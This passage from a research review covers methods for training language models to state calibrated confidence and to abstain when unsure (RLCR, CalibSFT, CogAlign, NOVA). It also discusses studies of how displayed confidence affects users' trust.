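| Correctness reward only | 64.2% / 0.732 / 0.315 | 43.9% / 0.642 / 0.515 |
| RLCR | 65.3% / 0.824 / 0.145 | 44.0% / 0.694 / 0.312 |
| C3RL | 65.6% / 0.684 / 0.281 | 43.4% / 0.622 / 0.480 |
| CalibSFT only | 58.5% / 0.799 / 0.142 | 46.4% / 0.612 / 0.255 |
| CalibSFT, then RLCR | 67.2% / 0.863 / 0.086 | 45.7% / 0.713 / 0.182 |
| CalibSFT, then C3RL | 66.2% / 0.797 / 0.144 | 44.6% / 0.630 / 0.174 |

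RLCR raised AUROC in maths from 0.719 to 0.824, while the correctness reward hardly changed it. This is hard to reconcile with the flat AUROC during training, but the test results probably deserve more weight because they cover 16 benchmarks. So RLCR seems to teach models, to some extent, to give correct answers higher confidence than wrong ones. C3RL improved ECE in maths but made AUROC worse, as one would expect if it had mainly lowered stated confidence.

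### Why rare confidence values stay rare

Reinforcement learning can only reward responses that the model produces. If a model almost never writes "40%", it has little chance to learn that 40% would have been a better statement of its confidence.

Suppose the model writes confidence value $i$ with probability $\pi_i$. Let $u_i$ be the average reward for writing it and $\bar u$ the average reward over all the values the model might write. The model computes each probability from an underlying score, called a logit, and training changes the logit for value $i$ in proportion to

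$$\pi_i\,(u_i-\bar u)$$

Training pushes a model only weakly towards a confidence value that it rarely writes. Suppose the model has a 40% chance of getting a question right and states its confidence as either 95% or 40%. If it writes 40% only 2% of the time, the push towards that value is about 0.006. If it wrote the two values equally often, the push would be about 0.076, or 13 times as large. Damani and colleagues used 32 responses per question for RLCR, and a value with a 2% probability would be missing from more than half of the groups of that size.

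When an answer has a 40% chance of being correct, a model that never states less than 80% confidence has an expected Brier score at least 0.16 worse than one that states 40%.

### Giving the model a wider range to start from

CalibSFT teaches the model to use the whole scale before reinforcement learning begins. The researchers sample 50 responses to each training question and replace the confidence in each one with a target:

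$$c^* = \tfrac12 q + \tfrac12 z$$

Here $q$ is the share of the 50 responses that are right, and $z$ is 1 if the response is right and 0 if it is wrong. If 20 of the 50 are right, $q$ is 0.4, so right responses get a target of 0.7 and wrong ones 0.2. The average target is 0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.4, the same as $q$. For each question, the average target equals the model's success rate, and right responses get higher targets than wrong ones.

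The model answered many questions either correctly every time or incorrectly every time, so 61% of the targets were exactly 0 or 1. To stop the model from learning only those two values, the researchers drew equal numbers of examples for each target. They also trained it to copy the reasoning and answer only from correct responses, and to learn only the low confidence from incorrect ones.

Starting from CalibSFT improved average ECE and AUROC for all five confidence rewards tested, in maths and in other subjects. With RLCR, the correlation between a model's average confidence on a benchmark and its accuracy there rose from 0.77 to 0.96 in maths and from 0.51 to 0.73 in other subjects. CalibSFT also helped when the model had to state its confidence as "low", "medium" or "high", and when the model was Gemma 4 E2B instead of Qwen.

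CalibSFT is less impressive on its own. In subjects other than maths, it cut ECE from 0.469 to 0.255, but AUROC fell from 0.657 to 0.612. Stated confidence moved closer to actual accuracy but became a worse guide to which answers were correct, so reinforcement learning was still necessary. Even the best combination with RLCR had an ECE of 0.182 outside maths.

### A negative result and its rescue

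*Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (Cacioli, 2026) describes a smaller experiment whose training data contained hardly any low confidence targets. Cacioli published his plan in advance, including the result that would make him stop. He sampled ten answers from Gemma 3 4B to each of 2,000 trivia questions and counted how many were right. This count set the confidence target, from 5% if none were right to 95% if all ten were. He then fine-tuned the model to give its most common answer and state that confidence.

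The plan kept only the 1,107 questions on which the model's most common answer was right, to avoid training it on false answers. This precaution was reasonable, but it spoiled the experiment because the model could do well in training by writing 95% every time. The model had got all ten samples right on 963 of those questions, so the target confidence was 95% for 87% of them.

After the planned version failed, Cacioli tried again with all 2,000 questions. As a control, he shuffled the targets among the questions, so that the model trained on the same numbers but they no longer matched the questions. The table gives results on 1,000 new trivia questions.

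| Training | AUROC | Accuracy | Answers at or near maximum confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.554 | 57.2% | 97.7% |
| Planned version, right answers only | 0.509 | 49.6% | 98.4% |
| All 2,000 questions | 0.774 | 49.7% | 49.8% |
| All questions, targets shuffled | 0.501 | – | – |

Training on shuffled targets didn't help, so the gain came from matching confidence to the right questions, not from practice with the format. But the model almost always stated its confidence as either 5% or 95%. The answers it rated 95% were right 77% of the time, and those it rated 5% were right 22% of the time. It had learned to separate likely right answers from likely wrong ones fairly well, but its stated confidence was too extreme for both groups.

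Cacioli describes this as compressing ten samples into a single reply, because the number of right answers among the ten had an AUROC of 0.999. That comparison makes the ten samples look more useful than they would be in practice, since counting the right answers requires the answer key. A user without the key could see only how much the samples agreed. Cacioli calls the second result exploratory, and it needs replication.

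Accuracy on MMLU exam questions rose from 54.2% to 77.4% after the model had trained only on trivia. It can hardly have learned that much about exam subjects from trivia. The three versions of the model wrote their answers in such different formats that they had to be read with different programs, so a change in format is a more likely explanation than a gain in knowledge.

### Matching confidence to how answers scatter

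The share of correct samples doesn't show whether a model's wrong answers agree. Ten samples with the same wrong answer and ten with different wrong answers both score zero, although the model seems much surer in the first case. *From Sampling to Cognition* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) therefore proposes a training target that accounts for how much the answers vary. This target is closer to faithful calibration, in which stated confidence matches a model's internal uncertainty, than to a pure estimate of accuracy.

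They sample ten answers and group them by meaning. Let $s$ be the share that are right, $a$ the share that abstain, and $H$ the entropy of the rest, divided by its largest possible value, $\log 10$. The target is

$$C=\begin{cases}0.25\,(1-a)(1-H) & \text{if } s=0\\ s+0.25\,(1-s)\,H & \text{if } s>0\end{cases}$$

In the second case, abstentions count as one of the groups of wrong answers. Ten copies of one false answer get a target of 0.25, and ten different false answers get 0. Five right answers and five copies of one wrong answer get 0.5. If the five wrong answers are all different, the target rises to about 0.59, on the theory that the right answer then has no strong rival.

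The training method, CogAlign, uses reinforcement learning to bring stated confidence close to this target, with a small bonus for a right answer. The penalty is the absolute difference between confidence and target. Because the target is a fixed number for each question, the model does best by stating that number. The same penalty would be a bad choice if the target were 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, because it would reward extreme confidence.

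On trivia and commonsense questions, CogAlign reduced Llama 3 8B's ECE from 0.265 to 0.075 and raised its AUROC from 0.594 to 0.642. For Mistral 7B, ECE fell from 0.273 to 0.078 and AUROC rose from 0.610 to 0.727. Accuracy hardly changed. Training on the raw share of correct answers instead gave higher ECEs of 0.102 and 0.148, respectively.

The better ECE in that last comparison is odd, because the new target is never lower than the share of right answers and is often higher. A model that matched it perfectly would be overconfident on average. The improvement must therefore come from how training went in practice, perhaps because the new target is easier to learn. The main results also compare confidence with correctness rather than with the model's internal uncertainty, so they are better evidence of calibration than of faithfulness. A faithful report of high internal confidence in a false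 answer isn't much use to a user anyway.

### From stated confidence to abstention

Calibration training alone doesn't make many more answers right. Outside maths, 54.6% of Qwen3-8B's answers were wrong before Wang and colleagues trained it with RLCR, and 56.0% were wrong afterwards. Hallucination falls only if lower confidence leads the model to abstain or someone to discard the answer.

In *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), most of them at ByteDance, tried to train this behaviour directly. They trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on about 17,000 maths problems and compared three approaches.

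The first followed the proposal by Kalai and colleagues. Each training prompt stated a confidence threshold and the matching penalty for a wrong answer, and the reward applied that penalty. This failed, as the model abstained about equally often whatever threshold the prompt gave, and too often even when wrong answers carried no penalty. Kalai and colleagues had found that existing models respond poorly to stated penalties, and training on the penalties didn't fix this.

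In the second approach, the model always answers and states its confidence $c$. A program then withholds the answer if $c$ is below the user's threshold $t$. Averaging the score for this decision over all thresholds gives the RLCR reward again, as Tan and colleagues also found. The new part is using the confidence afterwards to withhold answers. A variant that gives more weight to very low and very high thresholds produces a logarithmic score.

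The third approach doesn't require the model to state its confidence. Some kinds of reinforcement learning train a second network, called a critic, to predict the reward. If the reward depends only on whether the answer is right, the critic's prediction at the end of a response estimates the chance that the answer is right.

The researchers tested the models on BeyondAIME, a set of 100 very hard maths problems. They report how often a threshold of 50% led to a good decision, meaning the program showed a right answer or withheld a wrong one. The limits in the table follow from those figures and each model's accuracy. The last three models had no special training and stated their confidence when asked.

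| Model | Wrong if it answers everything | Wrong with a 50% threshold | Withheld | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, no further training | 70.9% | at most 66.2% | at least 4.7% | 0.715 |
| Correctness reward only | 63.9% | at most 61.2% | at least 2.7% | 0.786 |
| RLCR reward | 60.5% | at most 21.8% | at least 38.7% | 0.902 |
| Critic | 61.3% | at most 20.3% | at least 41.0% | 0.881 |
| o4-mini | 47.3% | at most 30.2% | at least 17.1% | 0.738 |
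| GPT-5 | 32.0% | at most 28.2% | at least 3.8% | 0.706 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 45.6% | at most 44.7% | at least 0.9% | 0.699 |

With the RLCR reward, the threshold removed almost two-thirds or more of the wrong answers. It also withheld some right answers, but these and the wrong answers still shown made up only 21.8% of the total. The model's accuracy was no lower than with the correctness reward. Training lowered the model's stated confidence, and the AUROC of 0.902 shows that it also made that confidence better at separating right answers from wrong ones, at least on the kind of problem the model had trained on.

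The paper's headline measure makes this point less well. It compares the ratio of right to wrong answers shown, averaged over all thresholds, with the ratio when the program shows everything. An answer with confidence $c$ passes a share $c$ of the thresholds, so the measure reduces to

$$\log\frac{\text{average confidence in right answers}}{\text{average confidence in wrong answers}}$$

Subtracting the same amount from every rating increases this ratio. If the averages are 90% and 80%, the ratio is 1.125, but lowering both by 40 points raises it to 1.25 without improving the sorting. The paper's score of 0.806 for one version of the small model, compared with 0.207 for GPT-5, may therefore reflect lower ratings as well as better sorting.

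The researchers also had the model rate each step of its solution, although its feedback covered only whether the final answer was right. They first multiplied the step ratings to rate the whole solution. This can hide overconfidence in individual steps, since ten ratings of 80% multiply to 11%. Using the lowest step rating worked better because it encourages the model to mark the weakest step. It raised the AUROC for individual steps from 0.617 to 0.788, with GPT-5 judging which steps were right.

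### Abstention on factual questions

Most worries about hallucination concern facts, so it matters whether the maths training carries over to factual questions. Wu and colleagues tested this on SimpleQA's obscure questions, where the small model gets only about 6% right. With a confidence threshold of 50%, the model would have answered 80% to 86% of the questions wrongly before training and withheld an answer on 8% to 20%. After training with the RLCR reward, it would have answered 40% to 46% wrongly and withheld an answer on 48% to 60%.

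Halving the errors is a real gain for a model trained only on maths. AUROC also rose, from 0.561 to 0.704. But the model still gave at least 50% confidence to many false answers, and a program that withheld every answer would have made far better decisions. The critic transferred less well.

The model's calibration error on these questions was 0.459, close to Gemini 2.5 Pro's 0.451. The paper calls it similar to Grok 4's as well, but Grok 4's was much lower, at 0.307. GPT-5's error was 0.098 and its AUROC 0.838. At the same threshold, GPT-5 would have answered at most 27% of the questions wrongly, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 with reasoning at most 34%. These are all models from 2025.

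Fine-tuning can also make hallucination worse. Gekhman and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, trained a model on question-and-answer pairs, some of which contained facts it didn't know. The model learned these facts more slowly than the familiar ones, and as it learned them, it made more mistakes about things it had known before. One explanation is that such examples teach the model to answer whether or not it knows the answer. Stopping training early prevented much of the damage.

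The training methods above mostly avoid this danger because they use answers that the model itself produced, but fine-tuning can still do harm. In Cacioli's planned version, the model trained only on right answers that it already tended to give, and its accuracy on new trivia questions fell by 7.6 percentage points.

### Confidence when some passages mislead

Much calibration training uses questions alone, but assistants often answer with search results in the prompt. In *NOVA*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested four open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, with three Wikipedia passages in the prompt. The models' average ECE across four question sets was between 0.41 and 0.58. These results alone don't show that the passages caused the poor calibration, since small models are often badly overconfident without any.

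In a more controlled test, two of the models received a passage containing the right answer, either alone or with two other passages. When the added passages supported a wrong answer, ECE rose by 31.6% for Llama 3.1 8B and 35.1% for a reasoning model built on Llama. Average confidence stayed about the same, though the contradiction should have lowered it.

The models became more confident on average when the added passages were on topic but didn't answer the question, and also when they were irrelevant. AUROC also fell, by 8.6% and 15.7% with the irrelevant passages. More text in the prompt seems to make an answer look better supported, even when the text has no bearing on it.

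The researchers wrote three rules for how a model should use passages. If the passages contradict one another, it should answer from its own memory. It should ignore irrelevant passages. If no passage helps, it should answer as if there were none. They then had each model repeatedly judge the passages, answer and state its confidence. They selected about 2,000 responses that followed the rules and had accurate confidence, and fine-tuned the model on them.

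The paper also tests only putting the rules in the prompt, so a reminder can be compared with training. The table gives average ECE and AUROC on the four question sets.

| Model | Plain request | Rules in the prompt | NOVA training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.411 / 0.605 | 0.314 / 0.667 | 0.266 / 0.751 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.366 / 0.730 | 0.323 / 0.697 | 0.264 / 0.768 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.407 / 0.657 | 0.373 / 0.615 | 0.311 / 0.679 |
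| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.437 / 0.654 | 0.388 / 0.571 | 0.344 / 0.723 |

The reminder lowered ECE for all four models but worsened AUROC for three, so it mostly made the models less confident without helping them tell right answers from wrong ones. Training improved both measures for every model. Fine-tuning on the answers and confidence figures without the judgements about the passages was less effective. The gains also held with passages from a real search system, although the reasoning model built on Llama then improved only in ECE.

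NOVA's main results don't show whether it makes models harder to mislead, because they measure confidence rather than how often a model adopts a false passage's answer. Accuracy stayed the same or improved for three of the four models. The researchers say that the rule about contradictions may lower confidence without correcting the answer. A trained model might therefore still copy a false claim but report lower confidence in it, which would help a user who pays attention to the confidence.

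The first rule is also doubtful as a general policy. When passages disagree, one of them may be right and the model's memory may be out of date. The model should use its memory only when it is more reliable than the passages, and it has to estimate this for each question. The rule also does not help when every passage repeats the same falsehood, because there is then no disagreement to detect.

Calibration training could plausibly reduce misplaced trust in the prompt. Models already follow false passages somewhat less often when they give their own answer a high probability, and Wu, Wu and Zou improved GPT-4o's choices by comparing its probabilities with and without the passage. But a model can learn to report its confidence more accurately without learning to use that confidence when it chooses an answer. To test whether calibration training reduces misplaced trust, researchers could give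 the same model right and wrong passages before and after the training and count how often it follows each kind.

### Whether displayed confidence helps users

To be useful, better-calibrated confidence also has to change what people do with an answer. *Understanding the Effects of Miscalibrated AI Confidence on User Trust* (Jingshu Li and colleagues, 2024) found that badly calibrated confidence made people worse at deciding when to rely on an AI system, and that people had trouble noticing the miscalibration. This is a good reason to calibrate confidence before displaying it, but users may not pay much attention to it.

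*When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) tested several confidence and source indicators on 5,151 American adults who used generative AI at least once a month. Each person saw one screenshot of a chatbot answering a question about caring for a houseplant, a simple physics problem or the dose of a blood pressure drug. The answer was either right or wrong, and it came with no indicator or one of five: a high or low confidence label, the same information in a speech bubble, a percentage (85% or 30%), source icons, or source icons with a confident or doubtful sentence.

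People who saw a high-confidence indicator rated the answer's accuracy at 3.77 on average on a scale from 1 to 5, compared with 3.62 for those who saw a low-confidence one. Average ratings were also 3.77 for right answers and 3.62 for wrong ones, one of which gave a starting dose five times the correct one. The displayed confidence therefore affected ratings about as much as the answer's correctness did, and both effects were small.

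Once the researchers told people whether the answer was right, the type of indicator no longer made a significant difference to their trust in the chatbot, while correctness made a very large one. Trust fell more among people who had seen high confidence, by an average of 0.57 points compared with 0.41. The researchers take this as a reason to prefer cautious indicators. But high confidence had also made people trust the chatbot more to begin with, so their trust had more room to fall.

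The experiment says little about whether *calibrated* confidence helps, because the researchers assigned high and low confidence independently of whether the answer was right. Anyone who relied on the indicator would have been misled as often as helped. People also had no decision to make and saw only one answer, so they couldn't learn whether the confidence was worth trusting. (Several of the researchers worked at Meta, which runs its own chatbot, when they did the study.)

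Even a perfectly calibrated number could mislead users who misunderstand what it measures. In interviews with eight other users, some took a confidence of 85% to be the chance that the answer was right. Others took it to be the share of the answer that was accurate, or how closely the answer matched its source. One thought high confidence meant that the system had already checked the answer, so she wouldn't need to. Several switched between meanings during the same interview.

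General warnings don't seem to solve the problem either. In a preregistered experiment with 500 people, *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026) found that information about the risks of using language models for health questions lowered people's trust in the models but didn't make them more confident about deciding when to rely on them. People who knew less about AI tended to lose more trust, without feeling any better able to decide.
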